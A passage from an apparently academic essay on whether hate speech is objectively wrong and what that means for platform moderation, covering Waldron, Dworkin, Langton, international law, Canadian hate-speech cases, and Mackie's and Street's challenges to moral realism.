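The argument next draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who described an ideal society in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else does. Waldron calls this shared knowledge assurance. A Muslim father taking his children to school benefits from knowing that the strangers he passes accept him as an equal, because he does not have to wonder how each will treat him. Assurance is a public good, like clean air, that many people maintain together and a few can spoil.

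Hateful posters and leaflets damage that good. The father learns from them that some of his neighbours do not accept him, and other bigots learn that they have company. Waldron worries more about lasting, visible material than about angry remarks. He also separates damage to people's standing from hurt feelings. In his view, the law may protect Muslims from the claim that they are all terrorists, but not from attacks on the Koran or the Prophet, however much those attacks distress them.

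Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, points out that Waldron's account has the advantage of needing less evidence about what readers of hateful material go on to do, which researchers dispute fiercely. On Waldron's view, publicly denying someone's equal standing is already an attack on that standing, and not merely a cause of lost assurance later on, as smoking is a cause of cancer.

Waldron's account has trouble explaining what was wrong with a racist leaflet in Mississippi in 1920. If hate speech is wrong because it undermines an assurance of equality, it is hard to say what the leaflet undermined, since Black Mississippians had no such assurance. Waldron can answer that they were entitled to it and that racist propaganda helped keep them from getting it. This is a good answer, but it depends on the entitlement, so the realist has to show that every person has a claim to equal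 standing, whatever their society thinks, before assurance can explain why hate speech is wrong.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, a review of the book Waldron made from these lectures, Leiter (2012) asks why the law should care about this harm more than the other harms speech does. When he imagines a Black family surrounded by posters calling them animals, he is appalled by the cruelty and the psychological injury to parents and children, and he finds "the public good of assurance" an oddly abstract name for what is at stake. He is probably right about what moves most people. But psychological injury depends on the victim's resilience, and some people shrug off abuse. Waldron's account at least explains why the posters wrong those people as much as they wrong anyone who is hurt by them.

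### Speech that ranks people as inferior

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by asking what people do by speaking. In the 1950s the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that many utterances are actions. An umpire who calls a batter out changes the batter's position in the game rather than describing it. Austin distinguished what speakers do in saying something, such as giving a verdict or a warning, from the effects of saying it, such as a riot in the stands.

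Rae Langton applied the idea to subordination in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993). Suppose a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacts a law by saying, "Blacks are not permitted to vote." In saying this, the legislator ranks Black people as inferior, makes discrimination against them legal, and deprives them of the power to vote. This happens even before any official turns a voter away. The paper was mainly about pornography, but Langton and others later extended the account to racist hate speech. If a racist speaker ranks people in roughly the way the legislator does, then hate speech is more like an unjust law or verdict than an unpleasant opinion, and it wrongs its targets even when nobody acts on it.

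The obvious objection is that the legislator and the umpire have authority, whereas an anonymous racist on the internet seems more like a spectator who shouts "Out!", which doesn't dismiss the batter. Ishani Maitra replies that a speaker can acquire authority when others let him take it. If a man on a crowded train loudly tells a Muslim woman that she doesn't belong there, and none of the other passengers object, they have in a sense allowed him to speak for them.

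Maitra's reply works for the train and for a small online group whose moderators say nothing. It works less well for a post among millions, since people who never saw the post have not consented to anything. The speech-act account therefore gives a good explanation of how some hate speech can be wrong in itself, but it does not cover all hate speech. It also suggests that bystanders can sometimes prevent the wrong by answering back, since the man on the train would have had no authority if the passengers had spoken up. Both accounts also assume that the targets really are equals, because ranking people by a real difference, such as placing a chess beginner below a grandmaster, wrongs nobody.

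### The claim in international law

Governments have written versions of both claims into treaties open to every country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins with "recognition of the inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, which implies that this dignity exists before anyone recognises it. Three treaties require states to prohibit certain kinds of speech. The United States joined all three late, on condition that it would not have to restrict speech that its Constitution protects.

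| Treaty | Speech that states must prohibit | US ratification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genocide Convention (1948), article 3 | Direct and public incitement to commit genocide | 1988 |
| International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965), article 4 | Spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred, and incitement to racial discrimination or violence | 1994 |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), article 20(2) | Advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence | 1992 |

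Article 19 of the Covenant protects free expression. States may restrict it only by law and only where necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting the rights of others, public order or "morals". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has reached opposite results on public morals in two cases about homosexuality, thirty years apart. In 1982 it considered a complaint that Finland's state broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. It found no violation, reasoning that public morals "differ widely" and that national authorities needed some discretion. In 2012 it found a violation in the case of Irina Fedotova, whom a Russian court had fined for displaying, near a school, posters that called homosexuality normal.

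Courts that have judged propagandists for mass murder have mostly distinguished incitement from hatred. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to death for crimes against humanity. Streicher had not ordered any killings, and the judges relied on articles in which he called for the extermination of the Jews, some of which he published when he knew it was under way. They acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a radio propagandist whose broadcasts were also antisemitic, partly because he had not urged anyone to persecute or exterminate Jews.

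The UN tribunal for Rwanda distinguished hate speech from incitement more explicitly. During the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM broadcast the names of Tutsis and encouraged listeners to kill them. In 2003 the trial judges convicted two of the station's founders and a newspaper editor of direct and public incitement to genocide, among other crimes. The appeals judges overturned part of that judgment in 2007. They held that hate speech is not in itself direct incitement to genocide, even if it prepares the ground for it, and they based the remaining incitement convictions on material from 1994. They also held that hate speech against an ethnic group violates its members' right to dignity. But they left open whether hate speech that does not call for violence could ever be grave enough to count as a crime against humanity, and one of them, Theodor Meron, thought it could not.

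American courts require more before anyone may be imprisoned for speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally, where some people were armed, that there might have to be "revengeance" against the government for suppressing white people. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The decision limits what governments may punish, so a person can accept it and still believe the speech was wrong.

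None of this proves that hate speech is objectively wrong. Realism holds that agreement doesn't make moral claims true, so a realist can't treat agreement between governments as proof. The history of article 20 is also uninspiring, since the Soviet Union and its allies, which jailed their own critics, supported it and most Western democracies voted against it. All three provisions leave out sexual orientation, although gay people had been among the Nazis' victims. The treaties state a principle as universal, but their lists of protected groups reflect the period in which governments wrote them. The treaties are better evidence that condemnation of incitement extends beyond a few liberal countries or companies.

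### From "wrong" to "should be removed"

A platform that accepts all of this still has to decide what to do about a post. One of the fixed points is that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure. Much ordinary online unkindness violates it, such as posting a friend's embarrassing school photograph to get a laugh, but hardly anyone wants the company to delete every such post. If even a conceptual truth about wrongness isn't enough, the decision to remove a post needs some further reason.

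Howard's two duties, to rescue people from harm and to avoid complicity in wrongdoing, supply the missing premises. The duty to rescue requires less of a platform. A passer-by has to pull a drowning child out of a pond but doesn't have to hire lifeguards, and likewise a company has to remove a dangerous post it learns of but doesn't have to look for others. The duty to avoid complicity requires the company to search for such posts as well. Howard compares a company whose recommendation system amplifies such posts to a dealer who sells a terrorist a larger weapon. Amplification can also fill a user's feed with abuse and crowd out the replies.

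In judging whether the burden is reasonable, Howard counts the public's losses as well as the company's. A platform could end its complicity completely by closing, but people would lose too much. The claim that hate and incitement are objectively wrong is therefore only one premise of Howard's argument. The others concern danger, foresight and burden, and a realist could reject any of them in a particular case.

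Lepoutre accepts Waldron's account of the harm but denies that it justifies a ban. He thinks a democracy can often restore its assurance by answering hate speech, especially when the state itself publicly affirms that the targets are equals, and that the main objections to this approach apply more strongly to bans. His argument is about criminal law, but it shows that someone can be certain that a poster is wrong and still want it answered instead of taken down. Whether answering it or taking it down works better is largely an empirical question.

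Leiter also objects to this step in another way. In 2012, Congressman Paul Ryan was proposing changes to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, that Leiter thought would leave many of them without essential care. Leiter asks why, if the risk of harm to vulnerable people justifies restricting speech, it would not justify restricting Ryan's. Most people would find that restriction absurd, so a defender of platform rules has to distinguish Ryan's speech from the racist's by something other than the size of the harm. The natural answer is that Ryan argued for a policy without denying that the elderly are equals. But this answer again relies on equal standing, which Leiter thought Waldron had overrated.

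### Opponents of interracial marriage also claimed the truth

Judge Bazile thought that God had separated the races and that this was true whatever people believed, so he did not see himself as enforcing the customs of Virginia. Anyone who says that racial hatred is objectively wrong is making the same kind of claim, with the same confidence.

Realists can reply as fallibilists, holding that a moral truth can exist even if we can't be sure we have found it. According to the review of *Moral Progress in Dark Times* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Markus Gabriel holds that good and evil are universal but that people can be wrong about specific questions, such as whether gay sex is permissible. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau allow doubt even about the fixed points, because other propositions have seemed evident after long reflection and turned out to be false. Realists also don't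 expect the truth to win people over. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau write in *The Moral Universe* that many people have ignored or repudiated the moral order the book describes.

The reply is sound, but it defends realism better than it defends a content rule, because a reviewer can only apply what she and her employer believe to be the moral truth. Bazile did the same. So the realist has to compare the grounds for Bazile's belief with the grounds for the belief behind the rule. Bazile's belief depended on a claim about God's intentions that he had no way to check, and other defenders of the bans relied on false claims about heredity. Without those claims, the bans are a severe penalty on people because of their ancestry, which is very close to something on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list. The belief that it is wrong to incite attacks on people for their race does not depend on such claims,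 and no discovery about genetics would refute it.

This comparison gives good reason for confidence about the central cases and much less about the rest. The idea of a conceptual deficiency also carries some danger. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that people who reject the fixed points are not their equals as judges of morality, so such people's dissent doesn't count as evidence against the fixed points. That seems right about someone who approves of slaughter for fun. But a company that took the same attitude to users who disagree with it about religion or gender would have stopped listening to its critics, which is what worried Mill. Ingram's demand that philosophers justify an accusation of conceptual deficiency is a good rule for companies too.

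### Unclear borders

Many people object that nobody can define hate. Before 2015, many readers thought the French satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*'s cartoons of Muslims were racist, while the paper described them as ironic. Reasonable people disagree about whether the cartoons were hate speech. In January 2015 Islamist gunmen murdered twelve people in an attack on the paper. The comedian Dieudonné M'bala M'bala then wrote that he felt like "Charlie Coulibaly", merging the slogan of sympathy for the paper with the surname of a gunman linked to the attack. He received a two-month suspended prison sentence. Lepoutre thinks that vagueness about what counts as hate speech should affect what policy a society adopts.

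The usual reply is that a category can have clear cases without a sharp border. No one can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but midnight is clearly night. Posters depicting Black people as apes are hate speech if anything is. This fully answers anyone who infers from hard cases that hate speech does not exist or that nothing about it is objectively wrong.

This is only a partial answer for someone writing rules. Moderators can't leave border cases undecided, as a philosopher can, because they have to either remove each post or leave it up. On a large platform, even rare kinds of border case come up often. The distinctions are also harder to apply than they sound. Waldron says that people may ridicule the economic views of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, but that publishing the claim that its politicians can't be trusted with public money would be group defamation.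 Leiter does not see how anyone can call a person's central beliefs idiotic and depraved without lowering that person's standing. He has a point about people who build their lives around a religion or a cause, but race is an easier case because it isn't an opinion.

The boundaries of incitement are unclear too. "Someone should do something about these people" may be a threat or just a complaint. But the doubt is mostly about facts, such as whether the listeners are armed, and more information can often resolve it. With hate speech, two moderators can know all the relevant facts about a cartoon and still disagree about whether to classify it as hate speech, because they have different views of what it takes to deny someone's equality.

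The claim that incitement is wrong is also easier to defend because people need to accept less to agree with it. A person can believe that another race is inferior and still believe that it is wrong to murder its members, as many people did in 1732 and in 1920. But on Waldron's or Langton's account, a person must already accept that the targets of a racist poster are equals to see what is wrong with it, and past majorities denied that. Mill, the US Supreme Court and the drafters of the Genocide Convention disagreed about much, but all allowed some incitement to be punished.

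That advantage shrinks when a speaker promotes something other than violence. A call to burn down Jewish shops is wrong because arson is wrong, so a moderator can remove it without a theory of equality. But most people would not think a boycott wrong in other circumstances. To condemn a call to boycott the same shops because their owners are Jewish, the moderator has to explain why it is wrong to shun people for being Jews, which again relies on the principle of equal standing.

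## The view that some moral questions are settled and others are open

Mill's followers ask how sure anyone can be of a moral belief, and realists ask whether it is true. Waldron, who defends hate speech laws as a protection for people's equal standing, also asks whether a society is still debating the belief. In 2010 he wrote that the debate about basic racial equality is over, so a ban on racial vilification does very little harm to public discussion. He considered gay marriage still under debate and thought people should be free to object to it.

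### Dworkin on silenced opponents

Waldron was answering the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who supported laws against discrimination in jobs, schools and housing but opposed laws against hate speech. Dworkin thought a majority may force a law on its opponents only if they had a fair chance to oppose it, which requires "not just a vote but a voice". He thought people must be free to express prejudices and tastes as well as arguments, because a community's moral climate shapes its laws more than political speeches do.

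Dworkin argued that hate speech laws spoil the democratic justification for discrimination laws. Hate speech laws act "upstream", on the opinions that lead to discrimination, while discrimination laws act "downstream", on the conduct. If a state forbids a landlord to publish what he thinks of Pakistanis and then fines him for refusing Pakistani tenants, the fine, on Dworkin's view, enforces a decision that the state denied him a fair part in making.

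Taken literally, Dworkin's claim that hate speech laws undermine the legitimacy of laws against discrimination and violence is hard to believe. Almost every advanced democracy except the United States would lose the right to enforce its discrimination laws. Britain has both kinds of law, and Waldron asks whether the police there should stand by while skinheads beat up a Muslim taxi driver. Dworkin told him in an email that Britain was entitled, on balance, to enforce these laws, but with "a deficit in legitimacy". In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, he denied that this was a retreat, saying he had always thought legitimacy came in degrees, and added that nobody can justify a defect by saying it might have been worse.

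In *Does Regulating Hate Speech Undermine Democratic Legitimacy?*, Reid (2019) accepts that free expression is an essential political right but argues that hateful speech sometimes harms the democratic process more than restricting it does. If abuse drives Pakistani tenants out of public debate, they lose the chance to express their views too.

The argument is also weaker for platforms than for states, because it applies to a company only to the extent that the company controls the places where people form political opinions.

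### The graded list

If the deficit comes in degrees, its size depends on what the law forbids. Waldron imagines a man who opposes a discrimination law. He may oppose it because he expects to lose money, thinks it bad for the economy or distrusts the officials who will run it, and no hate speech law stops him from saying so. Or he may deny that the people it protects deserve protection, a view he can express mildly or harshly.

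| Step | What the man says | Would a typical hate speech law forbid it, on Waldron's estimate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4a | Governments need not show equal concern and respect to everyone | No |
| 4b | A racial theory shows that some groups are inferior | Perhaps, if he puts it hatefully |
| 4c | The protected people are no better than animals | Quite likely |
| 4d | They are like animals that people exterminate, such as rats or cockroaches | Almost certainly |

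The manner of speech matters to Waldron because most hate speech laws leave a lawful way to say roughly the same thing. Britain's law on stirring up racial hatred covers only "threatening, abusive or insulting" material, and Australia's exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith in a genuine public debate. A racist can therefore still put his opinion to the voters, so a ban on only the most abusive forms of speech may have a minimal effect on legitimacy. Such a ban still restricts what some racists can say. Waldron conceded in the lecture *Libel and Legitimacy* (2009) that the hateful form is part of what they want to express.

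Dworkin thought this defended an unnecessary law. He wrote that people hoping for support avoid talk of vermin and instead say that Jews invented the Holocaust for their own advantage, or that immigrants should all go back where they came from. He underrated the cruder kind of propaganda. The Rwandan radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and had a large audience, and anonymous users of a social network don't risk losing votes. But he was right that much of the speech that inspires hatred is milder than 4d.

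Blasi (2017), in *Hate Speech, Public Assurance, and the Civic Standing of Speakers and Victims*, suggests that the milder speech may do more damage. Readers can dismiss a man who shouts about rats, but a calm pamphlet arguing that Muslims cannot be full citizens makes the idea look respectable. British courts convicted Mark Norwood, an organiser for the far-right British National Party, for displaying a poster of the burning World Trade Center with the words "Islam out of Britain", and Harry Hammond, an evangelical preacher, for a placard that said "Stop Homosexuality". Both were convicted under a broader public order provision than the one Waldron defends. Blasi thinks that Hammond's conviction was an abuse of power, but also that British Muslims and gay people could reasonably find such displays as threatening to their standing as the speech Waldron would ban.

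The legal scholar James Weinstein cites cases like these to show that real hate speech laws punish temperate critics of Islam and homosexuality. Waldron replies that critics should judge the best drafting, not the worst. That is a fair way to judge the principle, but even the best-drafted law has to stop somewhere on the list, and manner alone can't determine where. A rule that stops at 4d silences few opinions but leaves much of the harm alone. Extending it to 4b would protect people better but silence more opinions.

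### Debates that are over

Waldron offers a further answer to Dworkin, which he admits is more difficult. He would share Dworkin's worry if a state banned contemptuous views about welfare recipients or socialism. But he thinks elementary racial equality, the basic equality of the sexes and freedom from violence are different, partly because people rely on them in nearly all their dealings with others and partly because modern law treats them as settled. Americans still argue about affirmative action, but they do so from the shared premise that racism is wrong.

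As Waldron reads Dworkin's theory, the losers of every debate have a right to reopen it, so racists must have a fair chance to persuade the majority next time, however long ago they lost. Waldron calls it "fatuous" to suggest that democracies still need racial defamation as a contribution to an open question.

Mill worried that people who never have to defend a truth stop understanding it. He welcomed the growing number of undisputed truths, but thought the loss of debate over them was "no trifling drawback". Waldron answers that if this means keeping racists around to improve everyone else's understanding of equality, minority families bear the harm. This is a good answer, but it isn't quite fair to Mill, who wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents by pressing the objections on their students. For example, a class can study the arguments for segregation without anyone putting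 up racist posters.

Waldron adds that the claim is no "all-purpose license" for suppressing dissent, and that he would not want it used by someone who thought the debate about socialism was over. He uses it only to answer the charge about legitimacy. The reason to restrict vilification is still the harm to people's standing, and the fact that a debate is settled only reduces what is lost by restricting it. A company that removed opinions because "that debate is over", without showing any harm, would be making an argument he rejects.

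Dworkin doubted that racial equality was settled, writing that it seemed "much less settled" in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States than it had decades earlier. He also thought it irrelevant whether the question was settled. He argued that a government owes all its citizens equal concern, but that private people don't owe strangers the concern they show their own children, and that a just government may not force anyone to accept an official view of human dignity. He was deeply offended by the common belief that atheists cannot be trusted to be moral, but thought people had every right to express it.

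His example of the children proves little, since a father can favour his own children and still accept that other people's are equal citizens. The atheist example is better, because the bigot does deny someone's moral standing. But the limit applies to coercive government, so it does not stop a newspaper or a platform from declining to publish the claim about atheists.

### The Owens case

Waldron's example of an open debate comes from Canada. In 1997 Hugh Owens, a prison officer in Saskatchewan, placed an advertisement in the *Saskatoon StarPhoenix* in response to Gay Pride Week. According to the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan (2010), it consisted of four biblical quotations about sex between people of the same sex, followed by a "not permitted" sign over two stick men holding hands. Owens was also selling it as a bumper sticker.

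Three gay men complained under the provincial human rights code, which forbade publications that exposed people to hatred, ridiculed or belittled them, or affronted their dignity because of their sexual orientation. In 2001 a one-person board of inquiry ordered Owens and the newspaper to pay the complainants $1,500, and a lower court upheld the order.

The appeal court reversed the decision in 2006. It acknowledged the long history of discrimination against gay people but faulted the board and the lower court for ignoring the circumstances in which the advertisement appeared. In 1997 Canadians were debating how the law should treat sexual identity. Parliament did not extend government benefits equally to gay and lesbian couples until 2000, and a court did not approve same-sex marriage in Saskatchewan until 2004. Against that background, the judges thought the advertisement read more like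 "a position advanced in a continuing public policy debate" than a message of hatred.

Besides relying on the debate, the judges held that the code covered only speech expressing extreme detestation and vilification, because much legitimate satire and criticism belittles people. A picture of two stick men might have been allowed under that test even without a debate.

Some conservative Christians thought Owens should have won simply because he was quoting the Bible. Waldron disagrees, since a sticker that used Genesis to recommend slavery would not be protected on that ground. He contrasts Owens with a motorist in Queensland, Australia, whose bumper sticker said that the only right gay people have under God's law is "the right to die". Waldron says Canada could still be arguing about the institution of marriage while treating it as settled that a person's basic dignity does not depend on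 anyone's opinion of their sexual life.

The two can be hard to separate in practice. A British judge convicted the street preacher Michael Overd for citing a verse of Leviticus that calls homosexuality an abomination, because the verse also prescribes death. Overd later won his appeal. His words were close to Owens's, and the punishment in the verse was close to the message of the Queensland sticker.

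Another Saskatchewan case shows that speech on an openly debated subject can still be hateful. In 2001 and 2002 Bill Whatcott delivered flyers against teaching about homosexuality in schools, which was a matter of public debate. The appeal court followed its ruling in Owens and cleared all four flyers. McColgan (2013), in *Case Law Canada*, reports that in 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the core of the hate speech provision but struck out some of its wording. The law firm Fasken (2013) explains that the Court found two flyers hateful because they portrayed gay people as diseased predators who would cause children's early deaths, and called for cutting back their rights. It allowed the other two, which accused a gay magazine of carrying advertisements from men "seeking boys".

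### Who declares a question settled

Waldron mentions several signs that a moral question is settled: the law treats the answer as a premise, "intelligent opinion" has made up its mind, nobody can imagine policy proceeding on another basis, and the remaining dissenters are politically powerless. He does not say who should judge whether these signs are present. He dislikes Canada's human rights commissions, which can summon citizens on the strength of private complaints, and prefers the English rule, which requires the Attorney General's consent for any prosecution for stirring up hatred. That rule makes prosecutions rarer, but an official who shares the prevailing opinion will not notice if that opinion is wrong.

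Mississippi's legislators in 1920 could have pointed to all of these outward signs to claim that the debate over marriage between Black and white people was over. The state's constitution forbade it, and respectable white opinion overwhelmingly supported the ban. No politician with a chance of office proposed anything else, and the people who disagreed could hardly vote.

Waldron has two ways to exclude cases like Mississippi's ban on intermarriage. First, signs that a question is settled are only half of his test. The settled matter must also be a fundamental of justice that secures people's equal standing, and a ban on intermarriage denies it. This gives the right answer, but the answer depends on a judgment about justice, as a realist would expect, rather than on settlement. Second, he can point out that the Mississippi act punished arguments for intermarriage however politely anyone made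 them. His own rule would have left an editor like Du Bois free to make the case even if the legislators had been right about everything else.

A third test is how the question came to be closed. If one side won because it jailed its opponents or kept them from voting, its victory is poor evidence that the question is settled. Weinstein (2017), in *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, argues that the long exclusion of Black Americans from voting may have made the whole legal system illegitimate toward them in the places that practised it. On this test, a question is settled only if the people with most at stake could argue and vote, and no longer dissent in large numbers. Mississippi clearly fails this test. The test also draws on Dworkin, since it requires free debate before any question can be closed.

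Waldron's approach has an awkward consequence if a settled question reopens. Suppose open racists win a quarter of the seats in a parliament. They are no longer powerless outliers, the question is open again, and restricting their speech damages legitimacy more than it did before, just when minorities have most reason to fear that speech. Waldron can say that the harm to be prevented has also grown, so the restriction may still be justified. But he would have to weigh that harm against the damage to legitimacy, and could no longer say that the damage is almost nothing. A realist who bans racial vilification because it is wrong does not face this difficulty.

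### Same-sex marriage since 2010

Same-sex marriage is a good test of the method because Waldron classified it before the outcome was clear. A platform that revisited his classification in 2022 would have found strong reasons to change it. Same-sex marriage had been legal nationwide for seven years, public support was at its peak, and in December Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which protects these marriages in federal law. But the act also states that reasonable and sincere people hold other beliefs about marriage, so Congress settled the legal question without treating the debate as closed.

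A federal judge drew the same distinction in the case of Chelsey Nelson, a Christian wedding photographer in Louisville, Kentucky. The city's discrimination ordinance barred her from stating her traditional view of marriage to customers. Judge Beaton, as quoted by the Christian website Standing for Freedom, agreed that the equal status of same-sex marriages is "fixed" as a matter of law, but held that government may not "conform speech to that development". Turley (2026) reports in *Louisville Shells Out $800,000 for Unconstitutional Demands on Christian Photographer* that the dispute then cost the city $800,000.

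Weinstein had imagined a similar photographer, Elaine, in a country that restricts what she may say against a discrimination law. He thinks the couple's interest in equal treatment would normally justify making her photograph their wedding, but that forcing her to do so after silencing her would be immoral. Waldron replied that voters wrongly kept from the polls by strict identification rules don't gain a right to disobey the laws. Weinstein answered that those rules don't single voters out for their opinions. A closer comparison is a city that stops opponents of a property tax from voting and then charges them the tax.

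Weinstein has the stronger argument here, though Elaine's case requires both a severe restriction and a serious religious objection. He also doubts that reasonable people can disagree about photographing a same-sex wedding but never about photographing an interracial one, and mentions a photographer whose Black nationalist religion forbids photographing interracial weddings. The example is unusual, but it shows that a question can be settled in general while a particular case remains disputed.

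State legislatures have since resumed debating same-sex marriage, and most Republicans no longer support it. If a platform had declared the question settled in 2022 and removed arguments against same-sex marriage, it would now be deleting the majority view of one of the two main American parties. Waldron's 2010 classification of the question as open has held up better than a revision to "settled" would have.

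Agreement among groups that used to disagree may be a better sign that a question is settled than a large national majority or a court ruling, though he does not mention it. On interracial marriage, even the groups once most opposed came to agree with everyone else. On same-sex marriage, Republican support was still 32 points below Democratic support in the best year. Two cases are few to base a rule on, and a platform with users in Uganda and the Netherlands would find no such agreement on homosexuality.

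### Definitions of antisemitism

Few people in a modern democracy would defend hatred of Jews, so the wrongness of antisemitism looks settled, but people disagree bitterly about what counts as antisemitism. In 2016 the British government adopted the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. One of the definition's examples is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is "a racist endeavor". Supporters of the definition say that people remain free to call particular Israeli policies racist.

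Gould (2019), in *Is the 'hate' in hate speech the 'hate' in hate crime?*, uses the example about Israel to argue against Waldron's distinction between manner and viewpoint. Gould argues that the two are inseparable in everything people say, so no law can punish the hateful form of an opinion without also punishing the opinion. This goes too far as a general claim, because someone who calls immigrants cockroaches can drop the word and still argue for closing the border. But it fits the example about Israel well, because the objection there is to the claim itself, and politer wording would not help.

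In 2021 a group of scholars published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism as a rival to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. Under the declaration, opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not in itself antisemitic. But in January 2025, to settle lawsuits by Jewish students, Harvard University agreed to use the Alliance's definition in applying its rules on discrimination and bullying.

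Both camps accept that antisemitism is wrong, and each accuses the other of misusing the word. Some Jewish students see denying that Israel should exist as an attack on their equal standing, because it denies Jews a right that other peoples enjoy. Many Palestinians see the same claim as a statement about what happened to their families. By Waldron's reasoning this debate is still open, much like the one about Islam and terrorism, which he thought the law should tolerate even in its uglier forms, such as the Danish cartoons of Muhammad. Whoever writes the definition of antisemitism can close such a debate without anyone declaring it over, by classifying a disputed claim as something everyone already condemns.

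## Whether moral change counts against objective moral truth

Waldron can call a moral question settled without saying what, if anything, makes the answer true. Many people who know the history of the Mississippi act or Section 28 conclude that nothing makes it true. They reason that because standards of right and wrong have changed so much, there can be no standard beyond what people accept.

Changes in moral opinion don't by themselves show that there is no objective moral truth. Many educated Europeans once believed that God created the Earth in 4004 BC, while geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years. Nobody infers that the Earth has no age, or that it grew older as opinion changed. Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage, but concluding from this that there was never a right answer requires assuming that a subject contains no facts if people's beliefs about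 it change. Geology is a counterexample to that assumption, and so is medicine, since doctors once blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids.

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who denied that objective moral values exist, called the variation in moral codes "a fact of anthropology" and agreed that no view about ethics follows from it alone (*Ethics*, 1977). Anyone who uses moral change to argue against objective moral truth has to show that morality differs in some relevant way from geology, where beliefs have also changed.

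### Mackie on ways of life

Mackie looked for the difference in what best explains the variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* summarises his "argument from relativity", which runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes vary enormously, and moral disagreements are unusually hard to resolve.
2. One explanation is that objective values exist and that most societies perceive them very badly.
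3. Another is that people's codes reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. The second explanation is better.
5. So there is good reason to doubt that objective values exist.

Mackie gave the example of monogamy, which he thought people approve of because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie's "Moral Skepticism"* (2019), he said scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, but he found it hardly plausible to explain moral disagreement that way.

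Segregation fits this account well. White Southerners grew up in a segregated society and mostly thought interracial marriage was wrong. Few people disapproved of it in Sweden, which had no such system to defend, and within the United States non-white people were much more likely than white people to approve.

But a way of life can also explain beliefs about matters of fact. White Southerners' circumstances help to explain why so many of them believed false claims about heredity, and nobody concludes that heredity is a matter of opinion. Mackie therefore has to show that moral facts play no part in explaining even correct moral beliefs, such as Black Mississippians' opposition to segregation. For that he relied on a separate argument, that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe and that nobody can say how we would come to know them. The strength of that argument doesn't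 depend on whether moral standards have changed.

Gay rights fit Mackie's account less well. Most Americans who came to accept same-sex couples have never been part of one, so taking part can't be why they approve. Mackie could reply that their own lives had changed in related ways, for example because contraception had loosened the link between sex and having children. That is plausible, but his account explains less if "way of life" is defined that broadly.

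### Corrected beliefs about facts

Realists also attribute much of the variation to disagreements about facts, which often arise between people with the same moral principles. Suppose a father in 1970 wants to keep gay men out of teaching because he believes, as most Americans then did, that they are a danger to children. Later he learns that this is false and drops his objection, though he has believed all along that adults must not harm children. People who stopped believing that homosexuality was an illness, or that mixed marriages produced inferior children, may have changed their moral judgments in the same way.

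Mackie's answer, which Mizzoni discusses in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, was that people often react to something with immediate approval or disgust instead of reasoning from general principles. The father may have believed the stories about gay men because gay men disgusted him, in which case better information only took away his excuse. Surveys cannot easily distinguish this from a case in which the stories caused the disgust.

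Factual error cannot explain all moral change. Nobody could test Judge Bazile's claim about God's plan for the races, and Americans probably became less willing to let racists speak partly because they gave equality more weight. Correcting factual errors reduces the fundamental disagreement that Mackie's argument relies on, but does not eliminate it.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

While Mackie argued from the moral beliefs that vary, the American philosopher Sharon Street argued from those that hardly vary at all. Nearly everyone thinks that parents should care for their children and that people should return favours. A realist might offer such beliefs as evidence that human beings can perceive moral truth. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, thinks natural selection explains them better:

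1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say whether that influence is related to the moral truths they believe in.
3. If it is unrelated, our moral beliefs could be mostly true only by an incredible coincidence.
4. If it is related, the likeliest connection is that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
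5. So realists have no good account of how people could know moral truths.

The influence in step 1 is indirect. Our ancestors inherited tendencies to feel drawn to some responses and repelled by others, not explicit beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and mothers might not hold it against them. Our considered moral judgments would then probably be different too.

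In step 3, Street compares the realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. One could object that people can correct their moral judgments by reasoning, as a sailor can correct course with a compass. Street replies that we can test moral judgments only against our other moral judgments, so if natural selection has distorted most of them, it has distorted our reasoning about them too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also argues that moral reflection is not independent enough of evolution to rescue moral knowledge.

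For step 4, Street compares moral judgment with the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Someone who feels that a kindness calls for one in return behaves in a way that helped our ancestors reproduce. This explains the feeling whether or not it corresponds to a moral truth, so moral truths add nothing to the explanation.

Street calls her evolutionary premises speculations and makes her argument conditional on them. Some realists accept the premises but still resist the conclusion. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. On this argument, evolutionary theory adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

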